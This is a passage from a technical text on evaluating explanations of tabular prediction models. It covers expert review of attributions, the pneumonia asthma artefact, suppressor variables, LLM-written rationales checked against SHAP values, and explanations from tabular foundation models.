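Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of features. It ranked patients by risk slightly better than a random forest did, and people could read every term. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients,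 too, got care earlier and more aggressively. A later conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that the 1990s neural network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern without anyone noticing.

The tests in the previous sections would not have caught any of this, because recognizing the problem requires knowledge of asthma. Suppose the asthma term subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of death, which lowers a 10 percent risk to about 7 percent. An attribution of −0.4 for asthma is then exactly right. Resetting asthma to "no" raises the score by 0.4, as the explanation implies. Different types of model agree on the direction, and predictions on held-out patients look accurate because those patients received the same care.

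### Writing expectations down first

Experts should write down their expectations before they see a result, because afterwards they can usually think of a reason for it. For each feature, the expert records the expected direction of its effect and any threshold where the effect should begin. The expert also lists features the model must not use, such as ID numbers, protected characteristics and anything recorded after the decision. The table compares illustrative expectations for pneumonia with the patterns that Caruana and colleagues found.

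| Feature | Expectation | Pattern in the additive model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Risk rises, mostly after 65 | Flat to 50, steep from 66 to 90, apparent drop above 100 | Match up to 100 |
| Body temperature | Risk rises with high fever | Much higher above 40.5°C | Match |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure | Risk rises above 30 | Low below 30, higher from 50 to 200 | Match |
| Heart rate | Lowest risk between 60 and 100 | No recorded values between 40 and 120 | Cannot judge |
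| Asthma | Risk no lower than average | Lower risk | Mismatch |
| Chronic lung disease | Higher risk | Lower risk | Mismatch |
| Treatment after admission | Forbidden | Not among the features | Match |

The last row passes, but it also explains the asthma problem. The model's data did not include the treatment, so the model attributed the effect of intensive care to asthma.

For explanations of single cases, the expert should state the expected direction of each feature's effect relative to the reference profile, because the sign of an attribution depends on whether the patient's value is above or below the reference value.

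Experts should then rate explanations for a sample of cases blind. Each expert first reads the patient's record without the prediction and lists the main factors and whether each raises or lowers the risk. The tester then shows the expert three unlabeled explanations in random order: the real one, one from another patient with a similar prediction, and a list of textbook risk factors compiled without using the model. The ratings of the last two show how much experts approve of an explanation merely because it sounds medical.

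The tester also has to measure how far the experts agree with each other, after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two doctors judge 100 listed factors, each accepts 90, and they give the same verdict on 84. Two doctors who each accepted 90 at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is only $(0.84-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.11$. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can be used with more than two raters. If experts agree barely more often than chance, a mismatch between one of them and the explanation is weak evidence of a fault.

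### What recent studies asked experts

Recent clinical studies use some of these safeguards, but rarely enough of them to show that an explanation is correct. Lella, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, asked three experts to judge lists of the top ten factors without knowing which model had produced them. They settled each judgment by majority vote and reported more than 80 percent agreement with the experts. But lists of merely plausible factors could score that high. If each expert independently accepted any plausible factor three times out of four, a majority would accept 84 percent of them. Asking the experts to judge lists swapped between patients as well would have shown whether the real lists did better.

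In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff saw 18 cell images, each with the model's prediction and an explanation, and said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. They agreed at least somewhat 96.9 percent of the time. Since they saw the model's answer before giving their own, the figure may partly reflect deference to the model. Including a few deliberately wrong explanations would have helped measure this effect.

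Other studies mostly measure how clear an explanation is. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three heart-risk cases and rated plots of overall SHAP importance 4.5 out of 5 and LIME explanations 3.1. They praised the plots for showing the main risk drivers at a glance and called LIME too technical. They agreed fairly well about which format was easier to use (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.71), but a clear plot of incorrect values might have scored just as high.

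Experts can also approve of an explanation without fully understanding it. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals about three kinds of explanation. Ten participants said the SHAP explanation fitted their own assessment of the case, while seven misunderstood something about the explanation, such as what the values meant.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* interprets clinicians' ratings more cautiously, as a source of hypotheses rather than evidence of clinical benefit. Five clinicians from one institution gave its SHAP explanations average scores of 3.60 to 4.60 on seven questions.

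Evaluators can check explanations against established medical findings instead of asking a panel of experts. *HepDecide*, a prototype for liver disease, found that platelet count had the largest mean absolute SHAP value in its cirrhosis model, which fits clinical expectation. But absolute values ignore direction, so the ranking would be the same if the model wrongly treated a low platelet count as a sign of lower risk. The SHAP values also describe a base model refitted on the training data, not the calibrated ensemble that the study evaluated.

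A different approach is to test whether explanations help clinicians. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes work by a group that the UK medicines regulator convened. The group used models of heart-attack risk trained on synthetic patient records. In a pilot study, explanations of single cases raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy, but some clinicians relied too heavily on the model's suggestions. As in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights, better decisions do not prove that the explanations describe the model.

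### Why agreement is a bad target

Suppose age, blood urea and asthma contribute most to a model's risk score for a pneumonia patient. A faithful explainer lists these three, and a doctor approves of two. Another explainer lists low blood pressure instead of asthma, although it barely affected this patient's score, and the doctor approves of all three. A team that chooses the explainer with the higher approval rate would choose the less faithful one and lose its only warning about how the model uses asthma.

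The textbook list from the blind test would also get full marks, although it isn't based on the model. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) warns that language models may name plausible credit-risk factors from general knowledge, so they can produce lists of this kind.

Defining faithfulness as closeness to the data, as Li does, is the same mistake. Under such a definition, the second explanation of the pneumonia patient could count as more faithful.

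A team can avoid this by testing explanations for faithfulness first, then using domain knowledge only to judge the model that the faithful explanations describe. Expert approval can still help to choose between two equally faithful explainers, for example because one produces explanations that are easier to read.

### Four causes of a mismatch

When an explanation conflicts with what an expert expects, the explanation may be wrong, the model may have learned something false, the data may be misleading, or the expert may be mistaken. Each cause has its own test. Testing whether the explanation is wrong takes the least work because it requires only the model.

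| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanation | Body mass index gets credit in a model that doesn't use it | Change the feature and run the model; the score doesn't move as stated |
| Wrong model | Risk of death appears to fall above age 100, where there are few patients | Retrain on other samples and check outcomes in new data; the pattern disappears |
| Data artefact | Asthma appears to lower risk | Find out how the records arose and compare people who were treated alike; the pattern disappears or reverses |
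| Wrong expectation | A doctor expects patients with 100 or more outpatient visits a year to return to hospital more often | The pattern survives the other tests and appears in independent data |

New data from the same hospitals would not reveal the asthma artefact, because the same treatment would produce the same pattern. Comparing patients with and without asthma within each level of care can reveal it, as these invented figures show.

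| | Share in intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

Patients with asthma die less often than other patients overall, but more often than other patients who receive the same level of care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests a related approach of adding a feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. The retrained model would probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk of death. A feature that records treatment is useful for diagnosing the model's problem, but the final model can't rely on it because the patient's treatment isn't known at admission.

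The outpatient example comes from another model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Many patients with very many outpatient visits are on dialysis, and this regular care seems to keep them out of hospital. The mechanism is the same as in the asthma case, but here the pattern is safe to use as long as nobody withdraws the care because of the prediction. Whether a pattern in the data is a fault therefore depends partly on the decision the model supports.

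When nobody compares explanations with expectations, an artefact can be reported as a finding. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing several explanations side by side, so that experts can spot conflicts with what they know. The paper applies it to a random forest trained on German Credit. Having no checking account lowered the predicted risk of bad credit, and so did having a "critical account". Having repaid all credits at the bank raised it. A loan officer would probably have expected the opposite in all three cases, but the paper lists "no checking account" among its best-supported findings because the explanations largely agreed. The three experts who evaluated the tool worked in visualization and meteorology, and they judged it on weather data.

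The explanations were probably faithful, and the category names were wrong. According to South German Credit, the corrected version of the dataset, the category named "no checking account" actually means a balance of at least 200 marks or a salary paid in for at least a year, and the names "critical account" and "all credits at this bank paid back duly" were swapped. With the correct names, all three effects are in the expected direction.

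Once a team has found the cause, the repair depends on the model. An additive model has a separate term for asthma. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows how to set that term to zero, which gives patients with asthma an average risk. The paper calls this a conservative edit, since their real risk may be above average. Boosted trees have no separate asthma term. If the team deletes the asthma column and retrains, the new model may learn much of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

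### A feature that only cancels noise

An explanation can also conflict with an expert's knowledge when the model, the explanation and the data are all fine. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal case. Feature 1 is a signal plus noise, feature 2 is the same noise alone, and the outcome depends only on the signal. The best model subtracts one from the other:

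$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

If the signal $s$ is 1 and the noise $d$ is 2, feature 1 is 3, feature 2 is 2, and the model outputs 1. Relative to a reference of zero for both features, feature 1 contributes +3 and feature 2 contributes −2, even though feature 2 is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Perturbation tests confirm the −2, because resetting feature 2 to zero raises the output from 1 to 3. Removing the feature and retraining also makes it look important, since a model with only feature 1 can't separate signal from noise. Conditional replacement gives the feature a smaller but nonzero attribution. Suppose signal and noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. Knowing only feature 2 leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing only feature 1 raises it to 1.5, half of 3, and adding feature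 2 then lowers it to 1. The Shapley value of feature 2 is the average of 0 and −0.5, or −0.25.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming et al., 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may subtract the usual value for the patient's age. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 145 is then 10 points above normal, while a 50-year-old reference patient with a pressure of 125 is exactly normal. Compared with the reference patient, the 70-year-old's blood pressure contributes +20 to the model's output and age contributes −10. A doctor who takes the −10 to mean that old age protects against the disease will either reject a good model or learn something false.

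### What Haufe and colleagues conclude, and the reply

Haufe and colleagues (revised April 2026) argue that an attribution method needs the "statistical association property" to serve its usual purposes, meaning that it gives a feature a nonzero attribution only when the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Their earlier work shows that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all lack this property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives how common methods behave in a two-feature linear case, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failure in simulations.

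If a large attribution may belong to a suppressor, a doctor can't use it to judge whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, and a scientist can't treat it as a discovery. Haufe and colleagues extend this point to readable models, since a reader can see the weights of 1 and −1 in the example above and still draw the wrong conclusion. They also object to the usual faithfulness tests because these give an explainer a better score for marking the suppressor as important.

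The reply is that the −2 is, in Chen and colleagues' terms, true to the model and not to the data. Sarpong and Commey describe the same division among researchers who study Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all uses, because conditional replacement mixes up association and causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement in risk management, because the unrealistic rows in independent replacement can inflate the attributions of correlated features, but neither method removes the suppressor.

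Haufe and colleagues could answer that even "the model uses feature 2" is ambiguous. Editing only the feature 2 column from 2 to 3 lowers the output by 1. But if the noise itself rises from 2 to 3, feature 1 also rises from 3 to 4, and the output stays at 1. In that sense, the output doesn't depend on the noise. The attribution describes the effect of editing the column, but it is wrong about the effect of a change in what the column measures.

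Haufe and colleagues' argument holds against reading an attribution as a finding about disease or default. It is weaker when the question is whether the model uses a column at all. They point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute only to remove its influence from other features, and a developer needs to know that before changing the model. But a lender whose model uses sex to score applicants is treating them differently, whatever the reason, and an attribution that reveals this is useful.

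Their property is also too strict as a general requirement. Suppose a drug helps patients with a certain gene and harms an equal number of other patients by the same amount. The drug has no overall association with survival, but a good explanation for a single patient should mention it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this point about interactions and concludes that explainers need information about causes, not just associations between single features and the outcome.

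Haufe and colleagues recommend methods such as Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the example, Pattern gives Feature 2 no credit because it is uncorrelated with the output. But like conditional replacement, Pattern can credit a feature that the model ignores, so it is unsuitable for a US denial notice.

Nobody knows how common strong suppressors are in real tables, and according to the 2021 simulation study, this probably varies between fields. A tester can look for possible suppressors by checking whether each highly ranked feature is associated with the outcome by itself. If a feature isn't, but it correlates with another important feature, it may be a suppressor, and the explanation should describe it as an adjustment to that other feature. Adding a suppressor to the hand-written model in the minimum test set would also help, because the team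 would then know in advance how its explainer presents one.

### The default inside the loan grade

An explanation of the credit model that Pratama and Tseng studied can leave out something that affected the decision. A previous default ranks near the bottom of the model's features, with an average SHAP value of 0.0020 against 0.0768 for the loan grade, because the grade already reflects it. A notice that omits the default could therefore describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

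Suppose each step down in grade adds 0.6 to the predicted log-odds of default. An applicant is three steps below the top grade, two because of a previous default and one because of a short credit history, so the grade adds 1.8. If the tester deletes the previous default from the record but leaves the grade alone, the log-odds don't change. If the tester also recalculates the grade, the log-odds fall by 1.2.

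| Reason | Grade treated as an input | Grade split into its causes |
|---|---|---|
| Loan grade | 1.8 | – |
| Previous default | 0 | 1.2 |
| Short credit history | 0 | 0.6 |

Both columns are arithmetically right, but only the second is useful to the applicant. "Low internal grade" is also unlikely to be specific enough for a US notice. A lender should therefore test explanations on the whole process, including the step that produces the grade. If a loan officer assigns the grade by hand, the reasons have to come from that officer's assessment.

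Pratama and Tseng's account of the grade is plausible but not fully settled. They describe the grade as a function of the interest rate but also write that it determines the price of the loan, and the grade can't be both derived from the rate and used to set it. Retraining the model without the grade would test their explanation. If they are right, the previous default should move up the ranking.

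### From a contribution to a treatment

Treating a contribution as advice can be dangerous, even when the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful. In the readmission model, one patient had a 93 percent chance of readmission, and the six largest contributions came from drugs, including several for chemotherapy and one for the nausea it causes. Together they added about 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Deleting the drugs from the record would lower the score, but withholding them would not make the patient healthier, because the patient received them for a cancer that was apparently responding badly to treatment.

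Caruana and colleagues warn that their model is not causal, even though people can read all of it. They add that its curves could change if someone added or removed correlated features and retrained the model. A causal effect would not depend on which other columns a hospital recorded.

Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. The tester can run the model with a different feature value to see whether the score changes, and can compare patients in the data to see whether those with that value have better outcomes. Testing whether changing the value would help a patient requires a randomized trial or a causal analysis whose assumptions experts can defend.

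Counterfactual explanations often move from the first claim to the third. The clinicians in the heart-risk study read statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". Trials have shown that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks, so the advice is reasonable, but the 15% is a change in the model's output. A faithful version would be "The model's risk estimate would be 15% lower if the record showed a cholesterol level 40 mg/dL lower". The doctor should use the trials to estimate how much the patient would benefit.

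## Testing written explanations and large pretrained models on tables

The 15% in the cholesterol statement was correct for the model's output, but the wording was wrong. Developers increasingly use a language model to turn an attribution into a few sentences that an applicant or patient can read. The tester then has to check the text against the attribution, and the attribution against the prediction model. A language model can also make the prediction itself from a row written as text, and any reasons it gives are then claims about its own behavior. Tabular foundation models don't write text, but they take the training rows as input along with each case, which changes what it means to remove a feature.

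### Three checks on a written rationale

Pratama and Tseng, whose credit model produced the conflicting SHAP and LIME rankings, also had a language model write a rationale for the model's decision. Their prompt contained the predicted probability of default, the applicant's details and the four largest contributions, each marked as increasing or decreasing risk. They propose three checks that a program can run on the finished text:

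- **Membership:** every feature in the text was among the contributions in the prompt.
- **Direction:** the text gives each feature the same direction as its contribution.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the feature with the largest contribution.

They tried the checks on a 34-year-old renter who earns $92,000 and wants to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The credit model predicted a 94 percent probability of default.

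| Factor | Contribution to risk | Claim in the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.3297 | Not mentioned |
| Home ownership status | Positive | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.0720 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.0569 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.0092 | Raises risk |

The rationale reads well but fails all three checks. Three of its four claims reverse the direction of a feature's contribution, and it omits the loan amount, whose contribution is nearly three times the next largest. It also cites age, which wasn't among the four contributions in the prompt, so the language model presumably took it from the applicant's details.

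This is a single case, and the language model was Phi-2, a 2023 model with only 2.7 billion parameters. The case shows that a prompt with the correct directions doesn't guarantee correct text, but it gives no error rate, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge.

A rationale can also pass the checks and still be wrong. The contributions here are averages of rescaled SHAP and LIME scores, which describe the credit model poorly. Categories split across columns can also cause errors. One column that raised this applicant's risk was "owns a home", presumably because its value was "no". The sentence "owning a home raised your risk" would pass the direction check, although this applicant rents. Combining the housing columns before writing the prompt prevents this error.

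Some evaluations measure only coverage. *NEURON* (2026), a system for clinical explanations, reports that its narratives covered 94 percent of the total SHAP attribution. A narrative that mentioned the same features but reversed the direction of every feature's effect would get the same score.

### Results with newer language models

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers trained random forests on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and picked 100 people with an unfavorable prediction from each dataset. Five language models then wrote a narrative for each person from the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted the claims, and a program compared them with the SHAP values. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct,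 with only one error in the direction of a feature's effect.

| Language model | Correct direction, all datasets | Correct direction, German Credit | Correct rank, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 60.5% | 72.5% |

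Phi-2's failure is therefore not typical of stronger models. But each narrative covers three features, so an accuracy of 98.6 percent per feature means that between 1.4 and 4.2 percent of narratives reverse the direction of at least one feature. A lender that sends 10,000 notices would send between 140 and 420 with such an error.

Most errors follow one pattern, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood. In 86 percent of the direction errors, the narrative presents a feature that helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. A larger share of women than men had this much experience, so the narratives gave the correct direction of the most important feature for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent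 of men, a difference that average accuracy would have hidden.

The prompts caused some of the errors. For a third of the students, all three features with the largest SHAP values pointed toward passing, yet the language models had to explain why the student was predicted to fail. Two of the models responded by describing strengths as weaknesses. A lender can avoid this by selecting the largest contributions toward denial instead of the largest in either direction.

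On German Credit, a narrative can be faithful to the model and still give the applicant false information. On this dataset, 43 percent of the direction errors involve three values that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk, including "no checking account" and a "critical" credit history. Both of these categories are mislabeled in the dataset, so a language model that reports the SHAP direction correctly will tell people with healthy accounts that having no account helped them.

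The two smallest models fit well with the claim in *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) that language models often write plausible justifications with no basis in the prediction model, but the claim is too pessimistic about Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it translates SHAP values into text. The remaining errors are easy to catch before anyone reads the text. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each feature's rank, direction and value, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. If the corrected text still fails, the lender can use a fixed template, as Pratama and Tseng recommend.

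### Removing the feature that everyone expects

Some systems let the language model choose which explanation tools to run. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called FAX, which breaks its first draft of an explanation into claims, tests the uncertain ones by editing the case and rerunning the prediction model, and removes or rewrites any that fail.

One study compared FAX with five other methods on boosted-tree models for the Diabetes, COMPAS and German Credit data, using 12 questions per dataset. It scored each explanation by turning it into predictions that the model's outputs could contradict.

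1. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of an edit to the case and the outcome that the explanation implies.
2. A program makes the edit and runs the prediction model.
3. The prediction is correct if the model's probability moves in the implied direction. It gets half credit if the probability moves by less than 0.01.
4. Predictions that merely copy an edit stated in the explanation count for less.

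Random explanations should score about 0.5. On the original models, a language model that used no explanation tools had the best average score, 0.74. It could do this because the prediction models had learned patterns that everyone would expect. For example, anyone who knows that past convictions predict reoffending can guess how a COMPAS score changes when the number of convictions rises.

To separate such guesses from knowledge of the model, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose for diabetes, the number of prior crimes for COMPAS, and the loan amount for German Credit) and retrained the models. The table gives the scores before and after.

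| Method | Diabetes | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.44 | 0.74 → 0.66 |
| Agent with tools but no claim tests | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| FAX | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

The language model without tools did much worse on COMPAS after the change. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's text gives the new COMPAS score as 0.54 instead of 0.44. The text also gives the new average over the three datasets as both 0.68 and 0.60, while the scores in the table average 0.63.

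On the diabetes data, the same language model's score rose. General medical knowledge about the remaining features, such as body mass index, presumably still matched the retrained model. A drop in this test is therefore good evidence that an explainer was repeating general knowledge, but a stable score doesn't prove that it was describing the model.

The half-credit rule also makes the test lenient. Editing a feature that the model no longer has cannot change the probability, so a false claim about that feature would presumably score 0.5 instead of 0. A stricter version would keep the column but reverse its values before training, so that someone with no convictions has the highest number. An explainer that relied on general knowledge would then get the direction wrong and score 0.

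Testing claims made little difference on these tables. On the original models, FAX averaged 0.70 and the agent that skipped the tests averaged 0.71. On the retrained models, FAX averaged 0.71 and the other agent 0.67. Testing helped much more on models that play a survival game, where general knowledge is less useful. It raised the score there from 0.17 to 0.46, while asking the language model to reconsider its draft without testing gave 0.18. One small language model, Qwen3-8B, produced both the explanations and the predictions used for scoring on the tables, so stronger models may give different results.

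### When the language model makes the prediction

A language model can also learn to predict from rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on the Adult income data and a heart disease dataset. They explain its predictions with their own explainer, TabSHAP.

1. Delete whole fields from the text. Deleting only the "5" from "age:50" would leave a person aged 0.
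2. Read off the probability of each answer, adding up variants such as "Yes" and "yes".
3. Measure how similar these probabilities are to those for the full row, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, divided by its maximum.
4. Repeat for many sets of fields. A field's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent.
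5. Shift the scores so that the lowest is zero, and rescale them to sum to one.

Chaudhary and colleagues note that these scores only approximate Shapley values. The scores also don't show whether a field raised or lowered the prediction. Suppose the model gives an 80 percent probability of default, which falls to 60 percent when one field is deleted and rises to 95 percent when another is. The similarities are 0.965 and 0.961, so the two fields look almost equally important, although the first hurt the applicant and the second helped. TabSHAP can help a developer see which fields matter, but it can't supply the reasons for a denial notice.

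Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP by deleting fields in its order of importance and tracking the probability of the original answer. The probability fell faster than when they deleted fields in random order or in the order from TreeSHAP applied to a separate boosted-tree model. This is reasonable evidence for TabSHAP's ranking, although the test favors TabSHAP because the method also works by deleting fields.

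Chaudhary and colleagues call the boosted-tree ranking a "proxy ground truth", and on the Adult data its correlation with TabSHAP's ranking is about 0.65. But TreeSHAP describes the trees, so if the language model relies more on occupation and the trees rely more on hours worked, a faithful explanation of the language model has to differ from the TreeSHAP ranking. They conclude that the two models do work differently. The correlation of 0.65 could reflect that difference or errors in TabSHAP, and the comparison can't distinguish between these causes.

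The gap between models can be much larger. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) computed SHAP values for four small language models and for boosted trees on three financial tables. The average rank correlation between the language models' SHAP values and the trees' ranged from −0.19 to 0.15 across the tables. The language models had not been trained on these tables and predicted only slightly better than chance, so there was little reason to expect agreement.

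A better test is to change one value, run the language model again, and compare the change in its prediction with the change the explanation implies. The tester can do this as with any other tabular model, because the language model's input is text that can be edited.

### Asking a language model for its own reasons

Language models can be asked to explain their own predictions, without a separate explainer. AlMarri and colleagues asked their four models whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, and compared the answers with the direction of the SHAP values. The answers matched for 25 to 50 percent of features, or 29 to 57 percent when the models also had to give a reason. Guessing would match 33 percent. The prompt gave only the name of a feature, without a row or a prediction, so the test shows that the models' general statements about a feature often don't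 match how they use it. It doesn't show whether they explain particular decisions correctly.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested counterfactual explanations of individual predictions. They built three tables small enough to run each language model on every possible row. One table, for predicting income, had 1,920 combinations of age and education. From these runs, they could find the nearest row that would change each prediction, which gave them a correct answer to compare with the model's explanation.

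When asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, seven models usually suggested one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the table 46 percent of the time. When asked for the smallest such change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of suggestions that reversed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent on average. Across all three tables, the models found the smallest sufficient change only 15 percent of the time.

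Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91 percent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording, so inconsistent predictions don't explain most of the failures. A lender that used such a model could easily tell applicants that a small change would get them approved when it wouldn't. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the more capable ones did no better, so a lender shouldn't assume that a newer model avoids the problem. The lender can check each suggestion by running the model on the suggested row before telling the applicant.

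Harry Mayne, the lead author, also led a 2026 study with a more favorable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on seven datasets, most of them ordinary tables about health, income and business. One model predicts an outcome for a row and explains its prediction. A second model then tries to guess what the first will predict for another real row that differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

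$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contain useful information. But for the models reported in detail, in about 6 to 15 percent of cases all five guessing models were wrong after reading the explanation.

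Some of the improvement may come from general knowledge, as in the COMPAS example. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same prediction. The score fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the four other families. An outside model with no special access could provide about 90 percent of the benefit. The shared part of the explanations may still be accurate, since these models probably reason in similar ways. The loss of 2 to 4 points is the best evidence that a model's own explanation contains information specific to that model.

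The second model may also ignore the explanation and answer from its own knowledge, a danger that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises about language models in this role. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without the explanation reduces the problem, because the knowledge it already uses affects both results.

The two studies test different claims. An explanation such as "high blood pressure was the main reason" can help someone guess the effect of a change without showing how large the change has to be. Neither result is enough to justify using such an explanation as the legally required reason for a lending decision, because the lender needs to know that the explanation is right for that particular applicant.

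### When the prediction also depends on the training rows

With boosted trees, the lender trains once and then scores each applicant with a fixed model. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN takes the labeled training rows as part of its input, so its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(x, D)$$

where $x$ is the case and $D$ is the table of labeled rows. If the lender adds last month's customers to $D$, every applicant's score and attribution can change, although the model's parameters stay the same. To recheck a notice later, the lender must keep the exact rows that it used. Baesens and colleagues note that some versions select a different set of similar rows for each case. Editing one feature of the case can then also change which rows the model reads.

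Removing a feature also becomes ambiguous, because the tester can either reset its value in the case and leave $D$ unchanged, or delete the column from both. In the earlier example, where the model outputs utilization and ignores the correlated balance, resetting utilization in the case lowers the score by 2. If the tester instead deletes the column from both, a foundation model will learn to predict from the balance, and the score will fall by only about 0.4, as it did under conditional replacement.

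Deleting the column from both has the same effect as retraining without it but takes seconds. Like retraining, it is the wrong test for a US denial notice.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes advantage of this speed by using TabPFN to estimate what a prediction would be if only some features were known. It either supplies only those columns or keeps the full table and marks the other features as missing in the case being explained. Both are forms of conditional replacement, so the results are true to the data, not to the model.

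*ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from the data and the prediction model's existing outputs, without running the model on altered rows. Its evaluation measures the correlation between these estimates and exact SHAP values. The approach is limited when models use different columns but produce almost the same outputs. The two earlier models do this because their utilization columns are nearly identical, so ExplainerPFN should give them almost the same attributions.

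LIME and SHAP also work on tabular foundation models, because they need only the model's outputs. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) tested them on the foundation model TabICLv2, using four synthetic tasks with known rules. They gave each explainer the number of features that determined the label, then compared the features it selected with the correct ones. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

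| Explanation | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME on TabICLv2 | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 |
| Kernel SHAP on TabICLv2 | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.556 |
| Integrated Gradients on TabICLv2 | 0.533 | 0.624 | 0.687 | 0.765 |
| TICL³'s built-in contributions | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 |

The known answer is the rule behind the data, so a low score may mean that TabICLv2 learned something else. This is a particular risk in the fourth task, where features outside the stored answer can also help predict the label. LIME's high score of 0.964 on that task therefore doesn't establish that it is the most faithful of these explainers.

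### What TICL³'s contributions describe

The last row of the table is for TICL³, which Eisenberg and colleagues designed to produce its own explanations. It first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole training table. For each new case, it finds the 400 training rows whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to the new case's, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. It adds the two models' outputs to get a score for each class, limits the scores to the range 0 to 1, and rescales them into probabilities. Its accuracy is 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points below TabICLv2's on four collections of datasets.

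A feature's contribution is its combined coefficient times its distance from the training average. The contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the linear score, so TICL³ reports its arithmetic correctly. Low scores in the synthetic tests therefore suggest that the linear rule itself often relies on features other than the ones that generated the labels.

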